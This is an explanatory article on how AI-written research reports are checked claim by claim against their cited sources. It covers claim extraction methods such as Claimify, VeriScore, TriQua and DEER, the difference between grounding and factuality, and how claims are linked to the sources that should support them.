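# Checking AI-written research reports claim by claim against their cited sources

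## What a claim-by-claim citation check measures

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user asks a question, and the agent searches the web or a paper collection, usually over many rounds, then writes a long report that cites the pages it used. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer one, often under the name "deep research". *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them.

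A claim-by-claim citation check measures how well the sources cited in an AI-written research report support its claims. The checker splits the report into factual claims, fetches the source cited for each one, and uses another language model, the judge model, to assess whether the source supports the claim. The output is a figure such as "81% of the citations support their claims".

Few readers could check every citation themselves. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four research agents on 100 expert-written tasks and checked their citations automatically. Reports from Google's Gemini agent contained, on average, 111 statements that the linked page supported. Only about 81% of that agent's citations passed, so a reader would have to check roughly 135 statements per report to find the bad ones. At two minutes each, that would take four and a half hours. Du and colleagues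 estimate that a thorough expert review of a report takes 30 to 60 minutes, but their reviewers graded coverage, depth, relevance and readability and did not follow the links.

Hard claims take far longer than two minutes to check. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a single one can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. In that study, PhD-level specialists judged claims from reports in their own fields. The researchers slipped in some claims whose answers they already knew, most with a planted error, and the specialists judged 60.8% of those correctly. The specialists had to judge against the scientific literature at large, which is harder than reading one cited page. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts paid to check citations each picked five to eight central claims per report and checked only those.

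### The four steps

Published versions differ in their details, but the basic procedure looks like this:

1. A language model turns the report into a list of atomic claims. An atomic claim asserts one checkable fact and makes sense without the surrounding text.
2. The checker links each claim to the citation that the report gives for it, and fetches the text of that source.
3. The judge model reads the claim and the source text together and returns a verdict, such as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not supported. A source supports a claim when a reader of the source would find the claim there or accept that it follows from the text.
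4. The checker turns the verdicts into a score.

Take an invented passage about an invented town:

> The Velmar tramway opened in 1904 (link A). It carried 2.1 million passengers in its first year and made a profit (link B). The city closed it in 1936 because buses were cheaper to run (link C).

Link A leads to a museum's web page, link B to the tram company's first annual report, and link C to a newspaper article from 1936. The three sentences yield five claims. In all but the first, the extraction step has to replace "it" with the tramway's name, because the judge model is given each claim on its own.

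| Claim | Link | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velmar tramway opened in 1904. | A | An opening date in May 1904 | Supported |
| The Velmar tramway carried 2.1 million passengers in its first year. | B | The same passenger figure | Supported |
| The Velmar tramway made a profit in its first year. | B | Accounts with a small loss | Contradicted |
| The city of Velmar closed its tramway in 1936. | C | A report of the closure | Supported |
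| The city of Velmar closed its tramway because buses were cheaper to run. | C | No reason for the closure | Not supported |

The sources support three of the five claims, so the passage scores 60%. If the checker had scored whole sentences instead, and required the sources to support every part of a sentence, only the first of the three sentences would have passed and the score would have been 33%.

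The version in *DeepResearch Bench* is a little simpler. A judge model extracts statements paired with the web addresses they cite. If several statements repeat the same fact with the same link, it keeps one. It then answers yes or no to whether the source in each remaining pair supports the statement.

### Grounding and factuality

A claim-by-claim citation check measures factual grounding, the degree to which a report's claims rest on identifiable sources that support them. It does not measure factuality, which is the degree to which the claims are true, whatever the report cites.

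A claim can be grounded in its cited source but false, or true but ungrounded. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compared machine-written biographies with Wikipedia and found passages that could lead to either case. Wikipedia's text on the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala said the film *Kick* had brought him "various" awards for a debut director, but a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one. If a report repeated the plural and cited that text, its claim would be grounded but false. Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, and Wikipedia's article on the newspaper names him among its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention this. If a report cited Arbore's article for the claim that he worked there, the claim would be true but ungrounded.

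The judge model must mark the Arbore claim as unsupported even if its training data contained the fact. Under the prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge may use only the supplied sources, not outside knowledge, and a source that merely covers the same topic does not count as support. Grounding is a narrower question than truth and more practical to check, because the checker needs only one claim and one source, while deciding whether a claim is true can require the whole literature.

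The share of claims that count as grounded also depends on which sources the checker opens. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split chatbot answers into atomic claims and compared them with the citation directly after the claim, with the other citations in the answer, and with pages the chatbot had retrieved. The citation directly after the claim accounted for the largest share of grounded claims, 30 to 46% depending on the setting. A checker that opens only that citation will therefore count some claims as failures even though another citation in the same answer supports them.

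### Rubric grades and reference lookups

Many evaluations of research agents instead have a judge model grade the whole report against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *DeepResearch Bench* has both kinds of score, and it removes the citations before rubric grading because long citation strings can disturb the grading. The agents from Google and OpenAI took the top two places on the rubric but the bottom two on the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to, with 81% and 78%. Perplexity's agent came third on the rubric and first on citations, with 90%. Four agents are too few to establish that good reports have worse citations, but these results do show that a rubric grade cannot replace a citation check.

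*CompareDR* offers similar evidence. Of its 1,099 criteria, 669 concern whether the report did what the task required and 144 concern evidence. Its evaluator looks up sources only for claims that could change its judgment. When Wu and colleagues withheld the results of those lookups from the scoring, the evaluator still agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, the same as with the results included. Either people who compare whole reports give little weight to what a source check finds, or the selective checks found too little to matter.

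Some benchmarks compare a report with a prepared list of facts that a good answer should contain. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of measure in their survey of the field. The comparison can show that a report left out an expected fact, but it doesn't check claims that aren't on the list.

A test that takes much less work checks only whether the cited works exist. The scoring scheme in *FundingClaw* (2026), a system that writes grant proposals, includes such a test. It takes five references that accompany quantitative claims, looks each one up in arXiv, Semantic Scholar or DBLP (three databases of papers), and gives full marks if at least four are found. This catches invented references but not real papers cited for claims they don't support. The Velmar passage would pass, since all three of its sources exist.

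Readers can't infer much from the mere presence of a citation. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI, a search-based chatbot, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that as of August 2026 no benchmark audited the full chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. A citation check covers the chain from the claim to the source passage, but not the source's reliability.

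### Origins

These checks take much of their notion of support from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls a sentence s *attributable to identified sources* if an ordinary listener would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source. In one example, a chatbot replies that "he was 25 years old", which in context means that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage with his birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports the reply, although it never gives his age at the release.

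Human annotators applied the test to chatbot answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, each against a single document, article or table. They first judged whether they could understand the text with the source hidden, since people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps from it. Five people judged each example, and an output failed if even one detail was unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether the text was factually true, and they left the quality of the source to other measures.

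*FActScore* scores a text by the share of its facts that a source supports, instead of giving the whole text an all-or-nothing verdict. Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic facts, and paid freelancers to check every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI. Because checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, they built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model label each fact true or false. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the overall scores from human checking, but were less reliable on individual facts. They used it to score 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

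*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) checks a model's sentences against the passages the model itself cites, whereas in *FActScore* the evaluators chose the evidence. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. The model may cite up to three 100-word passages per sentence from a fixed collection. An entailment model (a model trained to tell whether one text implies another) then checks whether those passages support the sentence. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about half of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote lacked full support. The entailment model matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence's citations jointly supported it, and 77.6% of the time on whether an individual citation was relevant.

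The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, dropped the fixed collection. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it splits a long answer into individual facts and checks them through Google searches. Because SAFE checks facts against its own search results rather than the answer's citations, it measures something closer to factuality than to grounding.

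All this material was easier to check than a research report. The biographies had roughly 110 to 150 words and 26 to 41 facts. Min and colleagues chose them because facts about a person's life are specific and rarely debatable, and because Wikipedia covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. For their score, they assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source contains no conflicts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues wrote that the method does not apply where facts are nuanced or debatable, or where sources often conflict. A report on whether a drug works, or on how a tax affected employment, contains many debatable claims and relies on sources that often conflict.

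*FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure on a set of its test prompts covering 38 topics, with Wikipedia in place of Google. The results barely changed, so Google added little beyond Wikipedia. ALCE's judge read at most three short passages per sentence, whereas a research report may cite a 40-page paper.

Huang and colleagues later tested SAFE, running on a newer model, on claims from research reports. It labelled 55.9% of them correctly. Going by their published figures, about three in five of the test claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done slightly better. SAFE correctly labelled only 40.6% of the supported claims. It relies on the short snippets that a search engine returns, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often scattered across a whole document.

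## Splitting a report into claims

Claim extraction, the first of the four steps, produces the list of claims that the judge model checks. If the list misstates the report, even a perfect judge will return verdicts on claims that aren't in the report.

### What makes a claim atomic

An atomic claim has to state one checkable fact, be faithful to the report and make sense alone. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists much the same requirements under the names indivisibility, verifiability, semantic integrity and context independence. To make a claim understandable alone, the extraction step usually has to add missing names, dates and conditions, which is known as decontextualisation.

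These requirements conflict. Take an invented sentence from a report:

> The trial of 312 adults found that the drug halved relapses, but only in patients under 40.

A careless splitter might produce three short claims:

- The trial had 312 participants.
- The drug halved relapses.
- The patients were under 40.

Each claim states one fact, but only the claim about the number of participants is faithful to the report. The report didn't state that the drug halved relapses in general, or that all the patients were under 40. If the source reports no overall benefit, the judge will mark the claim about relapses as contradicted, and the report will lose credit for a claim it didn't make. Or the judge may find the words "halved relapses" in the source and approve the claim without checking the age limit.

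A faithful split looks like this, once the splitter has replaced "the trial" and "the drug" with their names:

- The trial enrolled 312 adults.
- The trial found that the drug halved relapses in patients under 40.
- The trial did not find that the drug halved relapses in patients aged 40 or over.

The claim about younger patients combines an effect with a condition, so it is less atomic than "The drug halved relapses", but splitting it further would make it false. Rewording the claim about older patients as "The drug does not work in patients aged 40 or over" would overstate it, because the trial may have found a smaller reduction in that group or had too few older patients to tell.

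Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits easily into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, they leave atomicity out of their tests of extraction methods.

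### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson, at Microsoft Research, built an extraction method called Claimify. It takes a question and a long answer, and works in four stages:

1. **Sentences and context.** Claimify cuts the answer into sentences. It attaches some of the neighbouring sentences to each one, and can add the section headings above it.
2. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It discards the sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it without the unverifiable parts.
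3. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning and tries to settle it from the question and the context.
4. **Decomposition.** The model splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see what the report left implicit.

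The disambiguation stage covers two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word or phrase refers to, such as "they" or "next year". Structural ambiguity arises when the grammar of a sentence allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable farming at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. Claimify settles on a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This keeps misreadings out of the list of claims, but vaguely written sentences can go unchecked.

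Metropolitansky and Larson used three tests to compare Claimify with three other extraction methods: VeriScore, the extraction step of SAFE, and DnD, which splits and decontextualises in a single prompt. All four methods used GPT-4o to extract claims from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot, a search-based chatbot.

The original text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. The trial sentence does not entail "The drug halved relapses," because the sentence could be true and the claim false.

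Coverage measures whether the claims include everything verifiable in the text and leave out the rest. For the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a method that returns "numerous stars and stripes" has omitted the numbers, and one that returns "the flag is iconic" has included an opinion. A language model measured coverage by breaking each sentence into pieces of information, marking each piece as verifiable or not, and checking which ones the claims covered.

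Decontextualisation is harder to test, because people disagree about how much context is enough. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". This seems complete, but a web search might turn up Smith's opposition to regulating healthcare and lead the checker to reject the claim. For each claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. The result is good if the verdicts agree and the evidence found for the shorter version is relevant to the longer one.

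| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable information covered | Covered information that was verifiable | Good decontextualisation outcomes (Google search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify has the best balance, though its designers also designed the tests. The large differences are in coverage. SAFE and DnD had no instructions for sentences without factual claims, and they extracted something from nearly all such sentences.

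The methods differ little in decontextualisation, and none did very well. The short and long versions of a claim received opposite verdicts in 11.5 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of these reversals may come from the searches rather than the missing words. This should be less of a problem in a citation check, which opens the cited page instead of searching the web. For example, the podcast's transcript would not contain Smith's views on healthcare.

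### Verifiable claims and qualifiers

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions, advice and vague generalities. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives an example from a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The last sentence of the paragraph says that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. VeriScore extracts nothing from this sentence, while the splitting method from *FActScore* turns it into claims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody could check without knowing what it is a factor in.

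The restriction makes VeriScore miss many factual claims. In the Claimify comparison, it correctly skipped 98% of the sentences without a factual claim, but it also skipped about a third of the sentences that had one and covered only 56% of the verifiable information. A citation score based on its output would therefore leave much of the report untested.

VeriScore also keeps modifiers inside the claim, which makes the claim faithful but less atomic. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore extracts this as one claim. If only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails and the correct population figure gets no credit.

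TriQua, an extraction and scoring method published in August 2026, stores the core of a statement as a base fact with a subject, a relation and an object. For a statement about France's population, the base fact is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and the year and the exclusion of overseas departments are attached as qualifiers. A qualifier can give a time, a place, a condition, a cause or the origin of a statement. The judge reads the base fact together with its qualifiers and marks which component is wrong. A base fact with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, so the statement about France has three units and scores two thirds if only the year is wrong.

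Liu and colleagues tested this with five language models on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from *FActScore*. TriQua's scores differed from the scores based on human labels by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. So partial credit brought the scores less than one point closer to the human ones on these biographies, which consist mostly of simple facts.

Partial credit can also give a claim too high a score. TriQua's format would split the trial sentence into the base fact that the drug halved relapses and the qualifier "in patients under 40". If the result in the source was for patients over 40, the claim would still get half credit, even though it names the wrong patients.

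### Extraction from research reports

The tests so far used chatbot answers and biographies. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, tested extraction on research reports. DEER is a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Its extraction step gives a language model the full report as context, but asks for claims from only 10 or 20 sentences at a time, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. The model splits those sentences into atomic claims and assigns each claim one of six types:

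| Type | Description | DEER checks it against a source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has a citation in the same sentence | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section or paragraph | Yes |
| D | Introduces, summarises or restates the report's own content | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | No |

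Types B and C exist because DEER tries to recover citations that a sentence leaves out.

To test the extraction step, human evaluators went through two reports sentence by sentence and listed 728 claims with their types. Recall is the share of those claims that also appeared in the model's list, even if worded differently. Another model, GPT-5, checked whether each claim appeared in that list.

Han and colleagues scored the sorting into types with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Suppose that a report contains 100 checkable claims, and that a program flags 90 claims as checkable, of which 72 really are. Its precision is 72/90, or 80%, and its recall is 72/100, or 72%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

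F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 76%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a program can't get a high F1 by flagging very few claims, even if every flag is correct. When there are several types, researchers usually calculate F1 for each type and average the results.

| Model | Sentences per call | Recall | F1, six types | F1, checked or not | Cost |
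|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 96.3% | 59.3% | 80.4% | $1.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 92.7% | 62.6% | 80.8% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 92.2% | 68.8% | 80.4% | $0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 90.7% | 67.5% | 79.0% | $0.10 |

The recall figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how finely the models split a report. The human evaluators found 7.2 claims per paragraph, while GPT-5-mini found only 5.2 to 5.5. It still covered over 90% of the human list, so it must often have combined several facts into one claim. Recall also doesn't fall when a model adds claims that aren't in the report.

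Sorting claims into six types went much worse. DEER's instructions may be part of the reason. They put an author's own findings and experimental results in type E, but also exclude a paper's conclusions, results and findings from type E. One worked example extracts "This is crucial" as a type B claim, although it is an opinion and can't be understood on its own.

The F1 of about 80% measures how well the model separates types A to C, which DEER checks, from types D to F, which it doesn't. Han and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the step reliably identifies claims that require external evidence. Type F claims also require evidence, but they count as correctly sorted when the model leaves them unchecked. An F1 of 80% is also not hard to reach when most claims are of types A to C. If two thirds of the claims in a report were of these types, a program that sent every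 claim to the judge would reach 80%.

Han and colleagues say the larger batch size cuts the cost to about two thirds. In the cost column, that is true of GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5.2's cost falls to a fifth. Doubling the number of sentences per call halves the number of calls, so it should at most halve the cost. At least one of the GPT-5.2 figures is probably wrong or includes something else. The amounts are for the whole evaluated set, apparently the two annotated reports, so extraction with GPT-5-mini costs between 5 and 8 cents per report.

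### How finely to split

Researchers disagree about whether splitting sentences helps. The main argument for splitting is that a verdict on a small claim shows where the error is. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, add that splitting allows partial credit. They wrote example splits inspired by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. With these examples, a language model extracted about 43 claims per biography, compared with 20 for the coarsest method they tried.

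Splitting may also prevent wrong approvals. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for breaking up compound claims, is motivated by the problem that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can mask evidence against another part. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found repeated cases where the checker approved a multi-part statement on partial evidence when it was left unsplit.

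The argument against splitting is that every split can introduce an error. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where a checker judged a text correctly as a whole but incorrectly after splitting it. They found four ways that splitting could cause errors. It could omit context, including causal and comparative links, produce vague claims, such as ones about "this event", break simple facts into redundant fragments, or change the meaning.

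They then measured the effect with balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%. On sentences from Wikipedia, splitting in the style of *FActScore* raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 57.9% with the same splitting method, and 67.3% with VeriScore's, which produces fewer claims.

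Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let A(k) be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The whole text has complexity k₀ and each part has a lower complexity k₁. Let e be the error that one search for evidence adds, and E the combined error from splitting and from searching separately for every part. The benefit of splitting is then

A(k₁) × (1 − E) − A(k₀) × (1 − e)

If we ignore e, splitting improves accuracy for a judge that is right on 70% of whole texts and 85% of parts as long as E stays below about 18%. For a judge that is right on 90% of whole texts and 93% of parts, E has to stay below about 3%, because the better judge gains less from splitting but is exposed to the same errors.

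How finely to split a text also depends on its complexity. When Hu and colleagues forced a model to cut single-sentence claims into nine parts, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-sentence claims, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell with more. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise argues against a fixed rule and adjusts how finely it splits a claim to suit that claim.

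Other results are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave no consistent gain for smaller judges, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence, but not when every part received the evidence for the whole claim. Citation checks often resemble the second case, because the claims from one sentence usually share one citation.

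All these experiments combined the verdicts on the parts into one verdict on the whole text and checked whether that verdict was right. A citation check keeps the verdicts separate, because a user wants to know which claim failed. It also doesn't search the web for each claim, which removes part of the noise in Hu and colleagues' model. The evidence against splitting is therefore weaker for a citation check than for general fact-checking. The evidence suggests that splitting makes errors easier to find but doesn't make the judge much more accurate.

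*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits, 11 of which had problems. Five changed the meaning slightly, three failed to separate facts, two contained an unresolved reference, and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120 splits.

Wanner and colleagues found larger effects with older tools. They split biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models, into claims in different ways and scored the results. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest came from a method that splits sentences by their grammar, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The methods that prompt a language model to split the text all gave scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the finest and coarsest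 of them tied at 33.0%. The quality of the claims therefore affected the average score more than how finely the text was split. But for GPT-4's biographies alone, scores from the prompted methods ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%, a difference large enough to change the ranking of two systems of similar quality.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem in *DeepFact* by judging whole sentences, copied word for word, with the full report as context, partly to keep extraction errors out of their results. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. This is cautious, but the label doesn't show which part is faulty. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also keep cited statements whole. Reports from OpenAI's research agent had an average of 88 such statements, and those from Google's had 96.

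A compromise is to split the sentence but let the judge see where each claim came from. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) judges individual statements with the surrounding segment of the report in view. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tried checking each atomic fact a second time with the full claim as context. Wanner and colleagues recommend a simpler safeguard, which is to test every extracted claim against its original sentence and delete those that the sentence doesn't support. In their data, this raised the average scores by 2.5 to 4.2 points. This test would also delete "The drug halved relapses". Hu and colleagues also improved results by asking a model to look for the four kinds of splitting error and revise its claims. On the ChatGPT answers, this brought the *FActScore* method from 57.9% back up to 67.0%.

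The sensible rule for a citation check is to split a sentence wherever it joins facts that could be true or false independently, and to stop when another split would remove a condition from a claim.

### Hard cases

Some kinds of sentence cause trouble under any rule.

A splitter has to keep a full causal sentence as a claim of its own. "Sales fell because the factory closed" contains two events and a causal link between them. A splitter that returns only "Sales fell" and "The factory closed" has dropped the link, which is the part that most needs a source. Huang and colleagues included reversed causes among the errors they planted in reports to test their experts, and no judge could catch such an error from the two events alone. The Velmar example also needed the full causal claim, because the newspaper confirmed the tramway's closure but not the reason.

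A comparison such as "Norway spends more per pupil than Finland" depends on two figures and the relation between them. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, found that comparisons were among the hardest to check and that splitting a claim around its quantities helped a lot. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that having a model break numerical claims into yes/no questions hurt, because some questions concerned side issues and misled the judge. The comparison should therefore stay on the list as a claim, even if the splitter also extracts the two figures. If each figure has its own citation, the comparison needs both citations.

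A splitter must keep the hedges in the original sentence. When it tidies up a sentence, it can easily change "The supplement may slow memory loss" to "The supplement slows memory loss", an error that an entailment test should catch. A strict filter for verifiable claims might also treat "may" as a sign of opinion and discard the sentence. But hedged statements can still be checked. If a report says a study "suggests" an effect, a checker can compare that statement with the study.

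When a report says "X argues that Y", the splitter has to keep the attribution. Suppose a report says that an economist argues that a tax eliminated 40,000 jobs, and it cites a critic who describes this argument and rejects it. The report is right about what the economist argues, but the claim "The tax eliminated 40,000 jobs" would fail the check. Sometimes it isn't clear where an attribution ends. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasised the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John highlighted it or the writer added that interpretation.

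To turn a table cell containing "12.4" into a claim such as "Youth unemployment in Norway was 12.4% in 2023", the splitter has to combine the cell with its row label, its column label, the unit and the table's title. A method that starts by cutting text into sentences has no natural way to do this. Lists cause a milder form of the problem. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a description of what some company did. The line that introduces the list would show which, but in a long list that line may lie outside the context that Claimify gives the model.

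**Conclusions from several findings.** Reports often end a section with a sentence such as "Taken together, these trials suggest that the drug helps younger adults". It may have no citation and may not appear in any single source. Splitting it doesn't help, because the individual findings are already on the list and only the inference from them is left. DEER's instructions on type E are contradictory, so a model could classify such a conclusion either as the author's own finding, which needs no check, or as a claim that relies on earlier citations. The second reading is better for a citation check. The splitter should keep the conclusion whole and link it to the findings it draws on, so that the judge can assess whether they support it.

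## Finding the source behind each claim

Once the claims are listed, the checker has to decide which source to open for each one and retrieve its text. If either step fails, the judge model assesses the claim against the wrong text or no text, and the report may lose points for the checker's error.

### How far a citation reaches

A citation marker appears at one point in a text, and readers have to work out how much of the text it covers. In an example that Han and colleagues give their extraction model, a sentence cites a source for the instability of most perovskites (a class of materials used in solar cells) and then adds that "our new material is stable". The marker covers only the first half of that sentence. In other texts, one marker at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warn human checkers that the citation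 for a sentence may be in an earlier sentence or paragraph, or in a list of sources at the end.

One solution is to link claims to sources by a fixed rule. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser, not a language model, to find the citations in a report. A citation at the end of a passage applies to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. This rule takes little compute and gives the same links every time. But if a paragraph opens with a general remark and ends with a cited statistic, the judge receives the remark with a source the writer never meant for it. A sentence that continues a point after the citation gets either no link or the next source in the passage.

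DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, has a language model choose the links. Of its six claim types, A has a citation in the same sentence, B and C rely on one elsewhere in the report, and F needs one but has none. For types B and C, DEER uses a rule called back-tracking, in which a claim inherits the citations of earlier sentences that it depends on:

V(sᵢ) = C(sᵢ) ∪ ⋃ C(sₖ), taken over all k in R(sᵢ)

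Here C(sᵢ) is the set of citations in sentence sᵢ itself, R(sᵢ) is the set of earlier sentences whose content sᵢ relies on, and V(sᵢ) is the set of sources the judge reads. A language model chooses R(sᵢ).

Han and colleagues illustrate the rule with four sentences about solar cells, two in one paragraph and two in the next:

| Sentence | Content | Own citation | Type | Sources to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
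| s₁ | Multi-junction cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories | Source 1 | A | Source 1 |
| s₂ | The increase comes from layering different semiconductors | None | B | Source 1, inherited from s₁ |
| s₃ | The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | None | C | Source 1, inherited from s₁ |
| s₄ | The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | None | F | None |

For s₂, C(s₂) is empty and R(s₂) contains only s₁, so V(s₂) contains source 1. The hurricane claim does not depend on anything before it. In their conference slides, Han and colleagues mark it as not verifiable.

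Elsewhere, the paper describes source 1 as reporting an efficiency of 46.2% under concentrated light. If source 1 contains nothing else, the judge should approve s₁ and reject s₂ and s₃. Inheriting the citation adds two failures here, so inheritance doesn't always help a report.

The formula lets a claim inherit sources only from earlier text, so it can miss a citation that several claims share at the end of a paragraph. Han and colleagues mention this kind of citation when they explain the types. The procedure in their appendix is narrower than the formula because it records only one earlier position for each claim, so a conclusion that rests on two earlier sentences may inherit the sources of only one.

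### How accurate back-tracking is

Han and colleagues compared the inherited citations with links human annotators made. Their baseline was a sliding window, which collects every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. Precision and recall compare the collected citations with the annotators' choices. The Jaccard index is the number of citations in both sets divided by the number in either.

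| Method | Jaccard index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-tracking | 0.707 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Window of size 5 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.802 |
| Window of size 10 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.879 |
| Window of size 15 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.934 |

Back-tracking has the best precision, but its lead over the smallest window is under three percentage points, and it misses about a quarter of the right citations. The test also covered only the 131 claims of types B and C that the model had already classified correctly. Since the model often confuses the types, it probably performs worse on all such claims.

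The same caution applies to the coverage figures. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, 62.5% of the claims that needed checking had their own citation. They estimate that back-tracking raises the share that DEER can check to about 91%. Adding 74% of the remaining 37.5% gives about 90%, so they probably used a similar calculation, which assumes that the model recognises every claim of types B and C. Even so, a checker that ignored uncited sentences would skip more than a third of the claims that need checking.

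### Whether inheritance is too generous

One objection to back-tracking is that it makes the report look better sourced than it is. The checker supplies a citation that the writer left out, but a reader who wanted to verify the claim would still have to guess where to look.

Han and colleagues reply that an inherited citation is only candidate evidence. The claim passes only if the judge then finds support for it in the source. They also prompt the model not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim unless it clearly does.

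This is a good answer to the worry about false approvals, since a wrong link can't earn a point by itself. It doesn't help the reader who has to guess which source supports a claim, though. A report that cites once per section can get the same support score as one that cites every sentence. Han and colleagues also say the procedure is robust to wrong links, but that is true only for false approvals. If the model links a claim to the wrong source, the judge will probably reject the claim, even if a source that supports it is cited two sentences away. With a recall of 74%, this could happen often.

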